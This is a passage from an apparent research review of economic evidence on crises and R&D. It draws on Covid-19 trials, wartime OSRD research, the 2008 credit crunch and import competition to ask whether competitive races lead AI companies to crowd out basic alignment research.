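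Profit alone would have produced far fewer Covid-19 trials. Across 75 other diseases, a 1% larger market is associated with only 0.43% more trials. Agarwal and Gaule used that relation to predict the number of Covid-19 trials from how many people the disease might have killed and the incomes of their countries. Their central prediction is 150, about a tenth of the actual number, and under other assumptions the actual number was 4 to 26 times the prediction. They attribute the difference to non-monetary motives and early public funding, which governments paid before anyone knew whether a project would succeed. They also say that a new disease may have offered more untried ideas than an old one.

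So the universities that ignored remote work were among the leaders in Covid-19 trials. They responded to a public need when they had the means to meet it, but not to a commercial opportunity.

This is the main evidence that a crisis can increase the total instead of dividing a fixed one. The increase depended on new money, which not everyone got. Fink and colleagues describe small and medium-sized firms in Europe and the United States that cut their investment in patented inventions and reported a lack of funds. A fast-growing AI company may be able to find money for more near-term safety work, as governments did for Covid-19 trials, without touching its basic alignment research. A company that has promised its computing budget and best people elsewhere is more like the journal, with a fixed total to divide.

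The trials leave a large gap in the evidence, however, because the registry does not include the basic biology that might lead to treatments in the 2030s. A treatment that has reached phase 1 already has a specific use, so Agarwal and Gaule measured whether one kind of applied work displaced another. They also say that they paid less attention to the composition and quality of research.

### Quick projects and slow ones

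Even when total research increases, it can go to the wrong projects. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, argue that when a field becomes more lucrative, more firms enter, and competition among them favours work they can finish quickly. In their example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug for treating the disease is worth 6 if developed first. Whichever comes second is worth half what it would have been worth if it came first, because part of the problem has already been solved. Society therefore gets 10 + 3 = 13 if the vaccine comes first and 6 + 5 = 11 if the drug does.

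Some invented rates complete the example. Suppose that a firm makes 0.1 discoveries a year when it works on the vaccine and 0.2 when it works on the drug, and that it discounts future income at 10% a year. After the first discovery every firm turns to the remaining project, and each is equally likely to win it. The model then gives these expected values:

| | Start with the vaccine | Start with the drug |
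|---|---|---|
| One firm with no rivals | 6.00 | 5.67 |
| One of three firms, if the other two work on the vaccine | 3.14 | 3.24 |
| Three firms together, all on the same project | 9.43 | 8.36 |

A firm with no rivals starts with the vaccine. If two rivals are working on the vaccine, the firm does better by switching to the drug, even though the three would produce more in total if they all worked on the vaccine. If it finishes the drug first, the vaccine loses half its value, and most of that loss falls on the other two firms. The incentive to switch grows with each new entrant, because a firm becomes less likely to win the second prize and being first matters more.

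Bryan and his co-authors tested this using a commercial database of pharmaceutical projects for the first six months of the pandemic, before the large vaccine subsidies took effect. Vaccines made up 46% of the Covid-19 projects that firms began before 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and 19% of those they began afterwards. The share of projects that did not repurpose an existing drug fell from 64% to 47%. Inexperienced newcomers explain only part of these declines. Among firms that had already worked on both vaccines and drugs for infectious diseases, 76% of the early entrants chose a vaccine, compared with 51% of the later ones.

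Yet firms kept starting vaccine projects at about the same rate as before. The vaccine share fell because many more firms started work on drugs. Similarly, in the invented Company A, the share of people doing slow work fell even though none of them left it. Some of the later entrants might have chosen vaccines in a less crowded field, but that counterfactual claim depends on the model.

Bryan and colleagues fitted a fuller version of the model to 347 projects, of which 81 were vaccines. A planner who chose each firm's project for the good of society would have put about 140 firms on vaccines, or 74% more, and 17% more on new compounds. The model assumes that an invention is worth 2.7 times as much to society as its inventor earns from it. When firms in the model earn the full amount, 134 of them choose vaccines, which leaves only about a tenth of the gap for racing to explain. In the comparison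 of new compounds with repurposed drugs, the gap is smaller and racing explains about a third of it.

The 74% therefore results mostly from the 2.7. If private and social value were equal, the planner would choose 81 vaccine projects, the same number that firms chose. I put more weight on a different simulation, in which firms earn the full social value but hold different beliefs about their rivals.

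If all firms expect the slow entry of early 2020 to continue, 166 of them choose vaccines, compared with 108 if they expect the later rush from the start. Firms' beliefs about the competition seem to matter a good deal, even if racing accounts for little of the gap that actually arose.

The model also assumes that every inventor wants profit and, in its main version, that the race ends with the first success. Neither was true of Covid-19, though the results change little when a second invention keeps some of its value. The larger problem for the question about AI companies is that vaccines and drugs are both applied projects, so the study supports a claim about slow and quick work rather than basic and applied work. Basic alignment research resembles the vaccine only in being slow and in benefiting many people besides those who pay for it.

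### The cost of changing topic

Organisations can move money between projects more easily than they can move expertise. In Agarwal and Gaule's data, organisations with recent experience of trials on respiratory infections were 20 percentage points more likely to start a Covid-19 trial. But there were few of them, and they ran only about 12% of the Covid-19 trials, while organisations new to the subject ran the rest.

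*The pivot penalty in research* (Ryan Hill and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) measured how often researchers' papers become highly cited when they change topic. For millions of papers, it compared the journals a researcher cited in a new paper with those the same researcher had cited in recent work. Less overlap meant a larger change of topic. About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 2% of those furthest from it. Patents showed a penalty too, and it has grown over the past five decades.

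People who change topic may differ from those who stay, so Hill and his co-authors also looked at shocks, including Covid-19, that pushed researchers out of an area or pulled them into a new one. Covid-19 papers generally attracted a lot of attention, but here too, the researchers who had moved furthest from their earlier work had less impact.

The penalty gives research managers a reason to hire people for urgent work instead of reassigning staff. It also makes crowding out more harmful when it occurs, because the old project stops and the new one gets a less effective researcher. How much this matters in an AI company depends on how far researchers move from their previous work. The change is small for someone who studies the inside of neural networks and begins to examine the next model with the same tools, but large for a theorist of agents who joins a monitoring team. Citations are also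 a poor measure of near-term safety work, where a useful fix may never become a paper.

### Where these findings agree with the patent study

The remote-work patents, the trials and the drug projects all support the direct half of Heinrich and Yang's result. Work with an immediate use grew fast and took share from other work. The remote-work series also shows that such a shift can continue after the emergency if the demand continues.

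The claim that this came at the expense of more basic research gets much less support. Total effort rose, trials for other diseases recovered while Covid-19 trials were still numerous, and firms kept starting vaccine projects at the old rate. The best evidence of a loss is the drop in other trials in the spring of 2020, but closed hospitals seem a more likely cause than diverted staff. None of these studies measured basic research directly, so they can't rule out that it suffered. They do show that we can't safely infer a loss in one kind of work from growth in another, particularly when both are funded.

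## American war research, 1940 to 1945

Heinrich and Yang took their expectation that crises favour applied research from the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, who study how the United States organised science in the Second World War. During the war a single agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), directed civilian research on weapons and military medicine and deliberately put applied work first. That makes the switch away from basic research easier to identify than in 2020, when nobody announced one and economists have to infer it from patents and trials.

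Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, took the idea to President Franklin Roosevelt in June 1940, eighteen months before the United States entered the war. Roosevelt approved a committee for weapons research, and a year later he made it part of OSRD, which also had a medical committee. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that the budget grew from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million in 1942–43. For comparison, all American universities and endowed research institutes together spent $35.5 million on research in 1940, according to *Science—the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945).

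### How OSRD chose and ended projects

Ideas for weapons projects came from OSRD's specialist sections, the armed services or Allied governments. A section turned each idea into a proposal with a plan, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on proposals at a weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. In medicine, the laboratories submitted their own proposals, and panels of outside researchers gave each one a letter grade. Bush required first that a project help win the war, so he ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets, which he expected to matter only in later wars.

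A project could pass review within a week, and contractors usually started under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. The contract stated a problem and a date for the final report but left the method to the researchers. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, and OSRD normally extended them if the work was going well, so it could end a project by letting the contract run out. In May 1942 OSRD was backing five ways of making material for an atomic bomb. Researchers had given up on one of them by the following spring and on another soon afterwards, and OSRD handed the programme to the Army on 1 May 1943.

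### Penicillin, from the laboratory to the wounded

Others had made the basic discoveries about penicillin before it came to OSRD in 1941. Alexander Fleming had reported in 1929 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, and Howard Florey and Ernest Chain's laboratory at Oxford had purified the active molecule ten years later. But the Oxford group could not make enough of it in wartime Britain to test it on people. Florey travelled to the United States, where A. N. Richards, the chairman of OSRD's medical committee, promised to do everything possible to speed up production.

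Gross and Sampat describe two parallel programmes. In one, chemists tried to work out penicillin's structure and then synthesise it. The committee brought in nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture. Several firms were already working on the problem, so OSRD gave them token contracts without money, mainly to help them exchange information and license inventions. The other programme aimed to get more penicillin out of the mould. A government laboratory worked on the yield, and Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle, all reluctant at first, worked on production at their own expense. The committee passed information between them, negotiated antitrust waivers so they could cooperate, and helped them get scarce equipment.

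Because penicillin was scarce, the firms let the committee organise the clinical tests. Hospitals received the drug free in return for detailed case reports, eventually on more than 10,000 patients, and military doctors tried it on wounded soldiers. The results were good, and another agency, the War Production Board, recruited twenty firms to mass-produce it. One patient needed about a million units. In 1942 the firms made 40 million units a month, enough for forty people, and in June 1945 they made nearly 650 billion, enough for about 650,000.

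OSRD then shut down the synthetic programme, whose scientists had promised results within months but not delivered them. The programme's findings helped chemists develop important semi-synthetic penicillins in the 1950s, but were no longer needed for the war. Running two programmes also allegedly led some firms to delay building plants for natural penicillin, in case a synthetic version made the plants worthless.

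### Why a crisis might change the best policy

The standard economic case for public research funding comes from Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, who argued that markets provide too little research because its results are uncertain, hard to divide and hard for the inventor to keep from others. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) argues that a crisis requires more than this, because losses mount quickly and spending too little on research does far more harm than spending too much.

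In a crisis, speed matters more than cost. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) looked for contractors who already had the staff and equipment it needed, even though this concentrated the money in a few places. Ten universities received over 60% of it, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology alone received 23%. OSRD also paid generous overheads, 50% for universities and 100% for firms. Private funders can do the same. An AI company with a deadline, for example, can pay extra for a faster result.

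The preference for applied research follows from the same deadline. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of OSRD's leaders, explained that the time for basic research is before a crisis. A company afraid of a rival's next release could reason the same way. But OSRD made an exception for nuclear fission, paying universities to measure fundamental constants because nobody yet knew whether a bomb was possible. Its fission contracts came to $19 million, compared with $28 million spent on radar up to April 1943. Evidently, basic research could still get funded despite the urgency if a decisive weapon depended on it. By analogy, basic alignment research would be safest when a company can't release its next model without it.

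Trying several methods at once can save time. Suppose that two methods each cost $10 million, take a year and have an independent 50% chance of working. Trying the second only if the first fails costs $15 million on average, while trying both at once costs $20 million. Either plan has a 75% chance of success, but in one case out of four the parallel plan succeeds a year sooner. The extra $5 million is therefore worth spending if a year's delay would cost more than $20 million, which it easily could in a world war.

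Competing companies make parallel attempts anyway, but they lack someone who can see all of them, spread them across different methods and tell one team about another's failures. In the malaria programme, researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals, and a central survey collected the findings from over 100 firms and institutions. Even then, some firms would submit compounds only in confidence. This part of the model depends on a central body, preferably one that doesn't compete with the participants.

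Ownership is the most complicated step. OSRD's first contracts let the government decide who would own any inventions, and several companies refused to sign. OSRD then offered them first claim on the patents and kept a free licence for military use. However, the government usually retained ownership in radar, medicine and, eventually, fission, so OSRD relaxed the rules mainly where it needed a company's existing expertise. A public funder can give up ownership because it wants to use the invention rather than profit from it, but an AI company that gave its inventions to rivals would give up part of its lead.

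All of this is advice to governments, drawn largely from the history of one agency, and not a forecast of how any organisation will behave under pressure. Gross and Sampat also list the harm that crises do to other fields as an open question. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) describes managing disruption to the innovation system as one of four trade-offs that a government has to settle.

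### Did basic research suffer?

Total research effort rose during the war. Scientists also moved from basic to applied work, and the evidence for this shift is much more direct than it is for the pandemic. By October 1941, before Pearl Harbor, OSRD's projects had involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. MIT's radar laboratory grew from about 20 scientists to a staff of nearly 4,000. According to Bush, many leaders of the radar work had studied the atomic nucleus before the war.

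This looks like crowding out, but its size is unknown. Some of those physicists may have worked for OSRD only part-time, and the official data separating basic from applied research start in 1953, too late to show a wartime fall in basic research.

In his report, Bush compares basic research to capital. He credits the war's medical advances to a "large backlog of scientific data" from before the war, and acknowledges that most war research applied existing knowledge. The country had therefore been drawing on a stock of knowledge that it was doing little to replenish, and Bush warns that it can no longer count on "ravaged Europe" to supply more. He has no measure of that stock, but he does give figures for the shortage of trained people. About 150,000 science and technology students had missed out on bachelor's degrees because of the war, and he projects that by 1955 the country would be short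 of about 17,000 people with advanced degrees.

Conscription caused much of that shortage. The armed forces took every physically fit graduate student who wasn't doing war research, and Bush thought that too many scientists had joined the military. As with the closed hospitals of 2020, a general disruption coincided with a shift in research. Only the shift in research resembles what a rival's product launch might do to an AI company.

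Research had also been shifting towards applied work before the war. By Bush's rough figures, industry and government spent about six times as much on research as universities and research institutes in 1930, and nearly ten times as much in 1940. University spending grew by half over that decade but fell as a share of the total.

Bush was not a neutral witness, because he wanted a new agency for basic research and had helped draft the letter in which Roosevelt asked him for the report. His account of what OSRD did is still credible, but it is weaker evidence that the war had left science dangerously depleted.

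### The recovery after 1945

Bush proposed that the government spend about $10 million a year at first, rising to perhaps $50 million after five years, mostly on basic research in universities. He argued that industry would not fund enough of this work because basic research is "essentially noncommercial in nature". Congress debated the question for five years. Senator Harley Kilgore wanted an agency that also funded applied research on social and economic problems and spread its money more widely. The National Science Foundation, created in 1950, concentrated on basic research as Bush wanted, but its budget was small. By then the National Institutes of Health, the Navy's research office and the Atomic Energy Commission had taken over many of OSRD's remaining contracts. Public funding for university research therefore ended up well above its pre-war level, but most of it came through agencies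 with military, nuclear or medical missions.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, measured what the contracts did for later invention. They sorted patents by county and technology, and for each combination they calculated the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. Their main equation, which covers combinations with at least one OSRD patent, is:

ln(patents in year t) = βₜ × ln(OSRD share) + county-and-technology effect + year effect + error

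The coefficient βₜ shows whether places with a larger OSRD share had pulled ahead in patenting by year t. They had not before 1940, but by 1970 the most heavily funded combinations were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than those without OSRD funding.

Gross and Sampat also state that doubling the OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. These figures may be a little high, because Gross and Sampat treat the coefficient β as the percentage gain from a doubling, while in their equation a doubling multiplies patents by 2 to the power β. For company patents in the late 1960s, the coefficient of 0.188 gives a gain of 14%, not 19%. The same correction would reduce the 20% and 30% to about 15% and 23%.

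All of the gains were in the 5% of counties that had patented most in the 1930s. Some of the gains may reflect inventors' work moving between places, since patenting declined after the war in places with little OSRD funding. But in the technologies that OSRD had funded most, American patenting also grew over 50% more than patenting in Britain and France, so relocation within the country can't explain all of the gains. The study shows that a burst of applied research can have lasting benefits for the fields a government selects, but because it counts patents, it can't show whether basic research recovered.

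### What carries over to rival companies

The war supports the first half of the prediction for AI companies better than any of the pandemic evidence. Under an urgent threat, leading scientists stopped working on basic questions within about a year, and the reasons for moving them would make sense to a company under competitive pressure.

The postwar recovery of basic research applies much less readily to AI labs. The wartime shift to applied research was the policy of a temporary agency, which closed in 1947, and the government that had paid for the shift could also pay to reverse it, though Congress took years to agree on how. Nobody controls the combined research budgets of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their competition has no agreed end. A company that rebuilt its basic alignment research would pay for it alone, while its rivals shared the benefit. Vannevar Bush gave much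 the same reason for not leaving basic research to industry.

The initial shift may also be smaller because AI companies have no common funder. OSRD could draw most of the country's top physicists into its projects, but each AI company decides only for its own staff. Some may reassign their basic researchers while others keep them, and it is hard to predict which from the wartime evidence.

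## Corporate research budgets in the 2008 financial crisis

Patents and wartime contracts are only indirect evidence of how a company divides its budget between research and development. The Census Bureau asks companies directly in its surveys, and Mezzanotti and Simcoe used the answers of about 1,100 large American companies to study what they cut when credit became scarce in 2008. They could therefore use actual spending figures to examine total effort, share and the shift away from basic research. But these companies were short of money, while AI companies have competed during an investment boom, so the results don't carry over directly to AI.

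### Debt that came due in 2008

The surveys record each company's US spending on basic research, applied research, and development. In 2007, American companies spent 74.4% of their internal R&D money on development, 21.4% on applied research, and 4.2% on basic research. Companies' public accounts seldom give this breakdown.

Mezzanotti and Simcoe compared companies in the same narrow industry that had different amounts of debt to refinance. Comparing 2007 with 2008 would not isolate the effect of the shortage of money, because customers also bought less. Each company's exposure is its long-term debt due within a year, as of 2007, divided by its cash and other liquid assets. A company with $50 million due and $100 million in cash scores 0.5.

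The measure works because companies had usually fixed their repayment dates years earlier. A company that took out a ten-year loan in 1998 had to repay or replace it in the middle of the crisis, while one that did so in 2001 had until 2011. This accident of timing should have little to do with how much research either company wanted to do in 2008. The main equation is:

growth in R&D spending = industry effect + β × exposure + θ × forecast growth + γ × company characteristics + error

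The characteristics are size, profitability and the ratio of R&D to revenue. The forecast is included because companies with a lot of short-term debt may have been planning cuts anyway. In each survey, companies reported what they expected to spend the following year. Their forecasts were close to actual spending in 2006, 2007 and 2009, but in 2008 they spent 15% less than they had forecast. Including the forecast changes β only from −0.165 to −0.141.

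Two other checks support the design. Spending had grown at similar rates in more and less exposed companies before the crisis. The cuts also came mostly from companies that were already financially weak, such as those with little cash relative to their earnings, while stronger companies mostly kept their research budgets.

### Research fell and development held

An increase of 0.5 in exposure, about one standard deviation, reduced R&D spending by 8%. Research spending fell by 14%. Development spending fell by 1.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Within research, basic work fell by about 10% and applied work by about 15%, a small difference relative to the margins of error.

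The table applies these estimates to an invented company that would otherwise have spent $100 million, divided in the national proportions of 2007.

| | Spending without the extra exposure | Spending with it | Share without it | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $4.2m | $3.8m | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Applied research | $21.4m | $18.3m | 21.4% | 19.2% |
| Development | $74.4m | $73.3m | 74.4% | 76.9% |
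| Total | $100m | $95.3m | | |

The total falls by less than 8% here, probably because the typical company in the sample did not split its budget in the national proportions. Using more controls, Mezzanotti and Simcoe estimate that companies cut about four times as many dollars from research as from development.

Total R&D effort fell, and so did research's share of it. Companies cut both basic and applied research and protected development, rather than switching from basic to applied research as Heinrich and Yang supposed inventors did in the pandemic. If AI companies behaved the same way in a crisis, applied alignment research meant for future systems, including most work on scalable oversight, would be as vulnerable as theory.

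The contrast between research and development is less certain than it looks from the headline numbers. The approximate 95% range is a fall of 3% to 25% for research, and from a fall of 9% to a rise of 6% for development. Mezzanotti and Simcoe test whether each estimate differs from zero, not whether they differ from each other. If the two estimates are independent, the gap between them is about 1.8 standard errors, or 2.1 with the full set of controls, which is near the usual threshold for significance. The pattern is more believable because a study of Belgian companies by Czarnitzki and colleagues, which Mezzanotti and Simcoe cite, also found that research depended more than development on the money a company had available.

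Changes in how companies reported their spending could also be mistaken for changes in the spending itself. The Census Bureau replaced its survey between 2007 and 2008, and the new one asked companies to divide their spending in percentages instead of dollars. This affected all companies, so it should not have created a difference between more and less exposed ones. Relabelling is a harder problem, because a manager whose company is short of money has a reason to describe a research project as development. The data would then show a cut in research even though the project continued. An AI company could relabel its safety work even more easily, since it has no standard definitions to follow.

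The fall in total spending, at least, was real, because companies reduced their staff. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered the growth in the number of scientists and engineers by about 10%. Mezzanotti and Simcoe attribute roughly two thirds of the spending cut to labour costs. Their separate estimates for wages, materials, depreciation and other costs imply a smaller share for labour, just over half, but it is still the largest item.

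Cuts to staff may explain why spending didn't bounce back in 2009, since rehiring a research group that has found other jobs is harder than buying equipment a year late. The more exposed companies seem to have caught up a little in 2010 and then fallen behind again in 2011, although these later estimates are less reliable because some companies had left the sample.

The losses also varied by industry. In information technology and computing, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure reduced research by 18% to 20%, while development hardly changed. In life sciences and chemicals, the effect on research was small and could easily have been zero. AI companies would belong to the first group by industry code, but an AI company whose next product depends on new research may more closely resemble a drug company.

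### Citations fell more than patents

The cuts later affected the companies' inventions. Mezzanotti and Simcoe estimate that companies with one full unit more exposure had 6% to 7% fewer patents over the next three to five years, though this difference could be due to chance. Citations to their patents were 16% to 19% lower, a statistically significant difference.

NBER's *Financial Stress Can Squeeze the ‘R’ Out of R&D* (2023), a summary for general readers, reports these figures beside the 8% cut in spending, but the 8% is for half a unit of exposure and the 16% to 19% fall in citations is for a whole unit. For half a unit, citations fell by about 8% to 9%, roughly in line with spending, and patents fell by about 3%.

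Patent counts, the measure used in the pandemic study, would not have shown most of this damage, because companies that protected their development budgets could keep filing patents. But their inventions were less useful to later inventors, many of whom presumably worked at other companies, so the research cuts hurt those companies too.

### Why did companies protect development?

Companies didn't cut basic research more than applied research, which counts against the explanation that companies short of money drop the projects that take longest to pay off. The small effect in life sciences also counts against it, since research there tends to be slow.

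Companies may also have cut research because it had lower adjustment costs, meaning it was cheaper to stop and restart. Companies that paid outside partners to do more of their R&D cut research more, perhaps because they could rely on those partners later. But even companies without outside partners cut research by about 13% for each standard deviation of exposure, so outsourcing explains only part of the pattern.

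Mezzanotti and Simcoe then considered whether companies protected development because of rivalry. A company that stops improving its products may lose customers to a rival that continues, whereas the effects of cutting research take longer to appear. If so, companies should be more willing to cut development when their rivals are in trouble too.

To test this, they used ten years of patents from before 2007 to measure how closely each pair of companies' technologies overlapped, from 0 to 1. They then averaged the exposure of all the other companies, giving more weight to closer ones:

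rivals' exposure = sum of (closeness × exposure) ÷ sum of closeness

If a company had just two rivals, one with closeness 0.8 and exposure 1 and the other with closeness 0.2 and exposure 0, its rivals' exposure would be 0.8. An increase of one standard deviation in rivals' exposure reduced a company's development spending by 16% but had no detectable effect on its research. The company's own debts reduced its research but not its development.

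A simple model in the 2023 version of the paper shows how this could happen. Let s be the change in development that a company's own finances would justify, and w the weight it puts on them. It puts the remaining weight on what its rivals do:

change in development = w × s + (1 − w) × rivals' average change

Suppose that w is 0.2. If one company's finances justify a 10% cut in development and its rivals are unaffected, the company cuts development by only 2%. If every company is in the same position, they all cut by 10%. A company in such a market may have less money for development but feel unable to cut back fully unless its rivals do too.

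The evidence does not rule out that rivals affect a company's research. The estimate ranges from a fall of about 17% to a rise of about 24%, so the effect could be as large as the one on development. Companies with similar patents are also not always competitors. A company might cut development because companies with similar patents are producing fewer ideas for it to build on, and Mezzanotti and Simcoe acknowledge that such spillovers would have the same effect on total R&D as rivalry.

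The test also concerns rivals that ran out of money, whereas AI companies' rivals have had plenty. If the relation works in reverse, a well-funded rival leads a company to spend more on development. That would reduce research's share, but the company would have to cut research only if the extra money or staff had to come from there.

The clearest sign of crowding out is the difference between companies with average and higher profit margins. For a company with an average margin, one standard deviation more exposure reduced research by about 15% and development by about 2%. For a company whose margin was one standard deviation higher, research fell by about 23% and development rose by about 4%. The effect on total R&D was almost the same for both. The more profitable companies apparently moved money out of research to defend products that were already selling well. An AI company with a successful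 assistant would have a similar reason to do so, even if it were making losses and therefore had a low margin by this measure.

In the August 2023 version of their paper, Mezzanotti and Simcoe judged that, of these explanations, competition over technology fitted the full set of results especially well. By November 2024 they had added the tests of outsourcing and profit margins, and they concluded that adjustment costs and strategic concerns both mattered, without trying to say which mattered more. Their abstract on the Kellogg School's website still emphasises rivalry. The more cautious 2024 reading seems right, because the test of rivalry shows that competitors affect development but doesn't measure how much of the cut in research they explain. Mezzanotti's CV, updated in June 2026, lists the paper as accepted at the *Journal of Finance* but gives no issue (Mezzanotti 2026).

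### The ratio of research to development

The model of R^α × D^γ described earlier assumes that research and development pay off at the same time. Mezzanotti and Simcoe also work out what happens if research takes longer. Their result is:

R/D = b^k × (a/g)

Here R and D are yearly spending on research and development, and a and g are the productivity of each (α and γ in the earlier version of the model). Research takes k extra years. The discount factor b is the value today of a dollar next year, so b = 1/(1 + r) at an interest rate of r.

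The formula follows from comparing one extra dollar on each. In a steady year, the company adds K = R^a × D^g to its knowledge. An extra dollar of development adds g × K/D. An extra dollar of research adds a × K/R, but k years later, so it is worth only b^k × a × K/R today. If one of these were larger, the company could gain by moving a dollar to it. At the best mix they are equal:

g × K/D = b^k × a × K/R

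Cancelling K and rearranging gives the ratio. With an interest rate of 5% and a delay of five years, b^k is 0.78, so the company does 22% less research per dollar of development than it would if research paid off as quickly as development.

As in the simpler model, a lasting and equal rise in costs leaves this ratio unchanged. But a shortage of money can also make the company more impatient, which raises r and lowers the ratio. When research is slow, the model gives no clear prediction for the mix during a one-year shock like that of 2008.

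A race adds the risk that results arrive too late to be useful. The following extension is this reference's own and does not appear in Mezzanotti and Simcoe's paper. Suppose that in each year of the delay there is a chance h that the awaited results become useless, for example because a rival has already launched a system that makes them irrelevant. The results then survive each year with probability 1 − h, and the discount factor becomes:

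b = (1 − h)/(1 + r)

The last column of the table shows research as a share of R&D for a company that, without a race, would have the 2007 share of 25.6%. The interest rate is 5%, and research takes five extra years.

| Yearly chance that late results become useless | b^k | Research as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 | 25.6% |
| 5% | 0.61 | 21.0% |
| 10% | 0.46 | 16.9% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 10.1% |

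The race multiplies the ratio of research to development by (1 − h)^k, where k is the research delay in years, so the ratio falls most for research with long delays. At h = 20%, it falls by 20% for research with a one-year delay and by 67% for research with a five-year delay. It would fall by 11% to 28% over the 6-to-18-month horizon that Anthropic's interpretability team has adopted.

The right value of h depends on the project. An account of how one kind of network works could become useless when companies adopt another kind, while a theorem about all agents would still apply. But the risk that a dangerous system will arrive before anyone understands it applies to both projects. Some alignment results might also become more valuable as systems become more capable, which would favour research. The formula counts only the company's own gains and leaves out any benefit to rivals and the public.

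### Exploration in booms and slumps

Other research suggests that recessions can encourage companies to try new things. Manso, Balsmeier and Fleming (2019), in *Heterogeneous Innovation and the Antifragile Economy*, distinguish exploration, in which a company tries approaches that are new to it, from exploitation, in which it refines what it already knows. A company that explores loses some of the sales it could have made by improving its current product, but in a recession it has fewer sales to lose.

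In their model, a company has two periods and a choice between a familiar method and a new one. The familiar method succeeds with probability p. The new one is initially less likely to succeed, but if it does, the company learns that it is better than the familiar method and uses it again. If it fails, the company goes back to the familiar method. Trying the new method is worthwhile if its initial chance of success, q, is at least:

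p × d ÷ [d + δ × (s − p) × d′]

Current demand is d, expected demand in the next period is d′, the new method's chance of success after it has succeeded once is s, and the discount factor is δ. An invented example with p = 0.5 and s = 0.8 shows how the threshold moves.

| Situation | Demand now | Expected demand next | Discount factor | Lowest initial chance worth trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 10 | 7 | 0.9 | 42% |
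| Recession | 4 | 7 | 0.9 | 34% |
| Recession, company short of money | 4 | 7 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Boom in a fast-growing market | 10 | 40 | 0.9 | 24% |

A new method with a 38% chance of success is worth trying in the recession but not in the ordinary boom. A company short of money cares less about the next period, so it would reject the same method even in the recession. The last row goes beyond their model, in which demand only moves between high and low.

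Manso and his co-authors tested the idea on publicly traded American companies between 1958 and 2008. For each company and year, they compared the technology classes of its new patents with those of its patents from the previous five years. The score is 0 if the share of patents in each class is unchanged, and 1 if every new patent is in a class the company had not used in those five years. Companies explored more when their industry's output fell and exploited more when it rose, particularly in industries with large swings in demand.

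They also found a stronger effect in companies with easier access to money, as the third row of the table would suggest. The abstract of the published version, *Heterogeneous Innovation over the Business Cycle* (Manso, Balsmeier and Fleming, 2022), repeats the result on swings in demand but not the one on access to money, so I would rely on it less.

This need not conflict with the cuts of 2008. Mezzanotti and Simcoe compared companies with more and less debt during the same slump, and used industry effects to remove whatever the slump did to every company in an industry. Weak demand could have pushed all of them towards exploration while a shortage of cash pushed the more indebted ones away from research. The two studies also measure different things, since a patent in a class that is new to a company can come from pure development, as when a printer maker starts selling cameras.

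### A shortage of money and a race

Mezzanotti and Simcoe's results suggest that an AI company that ran short of money would cut research heavily, including alignment research, through the loss of staff. AI companies with plenty of capital are more like the firms in the sample that had enough cash and mostly kept their research budgets, so the direct result from 2008 gives no reason to expect these companies to cut basic alignment research.

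Extra capital might even encourage novel research. Mezzanotti and Simcoe cite a study by Krieger and colleagues in which drug companies that received extra cash invested in more novel drugs. In the formula, if cheaper capital lowered r from 10% to 5%, b^k would rise from 0.62 to 0.78 for research with a five-year delay. But a yearly chance of only 4.5% that late results become useless would cancel that gain, so a company with more money could still have good reason to prefer quick projects.

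A boom in demand may affect research differently from a boom in capital. Mezzanotti and Simcoe also cite work by Gu on a favourable shock to the drug market in China, after which companies strongly preferred clinical trials to earlier-stage research and in some cases cut the latter. This fits the finding by Manso and his co-authors that companies exploit what they know when business is good. An AI company with a popular product has a lot to gain from improving it now, although the prospect of a much larger market later is a reason to explore, as the last row of the table shows.

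Research can also become a smaller share of R&D spending during a boom, even if its budget isn't cut. According to the NBER summary, American companies' spending on development rose from about $125 billion in 1993 to almost $200 billion in 1999, in 2012 dollars, while their spending on research stayed at around $50 billion. Spending at the hypothetical Company A followed the same pattern.

Outside observers should therefore be able to distinguish a funding shortage from a well-funded race. A shortage should reduce the total number of researchers. In a well-funded race, the total can grow as companies hire for near-term work, and basic researchers need to move only if a company cannot hire enough people with their skills or get enough computing power for both kinds of work. Money does not remove these limits quickly, so AI companies could still crowd out basic alignment research during a boom.

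## Import competition and races between rival researchers

The 2008 shock was a shortage of credit, although companies seem to have protected development partly because of their rivals. The growth of Chinese exports from the early 1990s put Western manufacturers under direct pressure from competitors, which is closer to the position of AI companies. The two best-known studies of its effect on innovation, one American and one European, reached opposite conclusions.

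### American companies shrank

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, matched American patents to publicly listed companies. They then compared companies in industries where Chinese imports grew quickly with those in industries where they grew slowly, from 1991 to 1999 and from 1999 to 2007. An American industry that is failing for its own reasons may both import more and invent less, so they used only the part of the import growth predicted by China's exports to eight other rich countries, such as Germany and Japan.

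The table gives the estimated change in a company's results for each percentage point of its home market that Chinese imports gained.

| | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide sales | −0.79% | 0.41 |
| Employees | −0.75% | 0.41 |
| R&D spending | −0.95% | 0.39 |
| Patents by inventors in the US | −1.35% | 0.50 |

Chinese imports gained about 4.5 points in the average eight-year period, which implies about 4% less R&D spending and 6% fewer patents.

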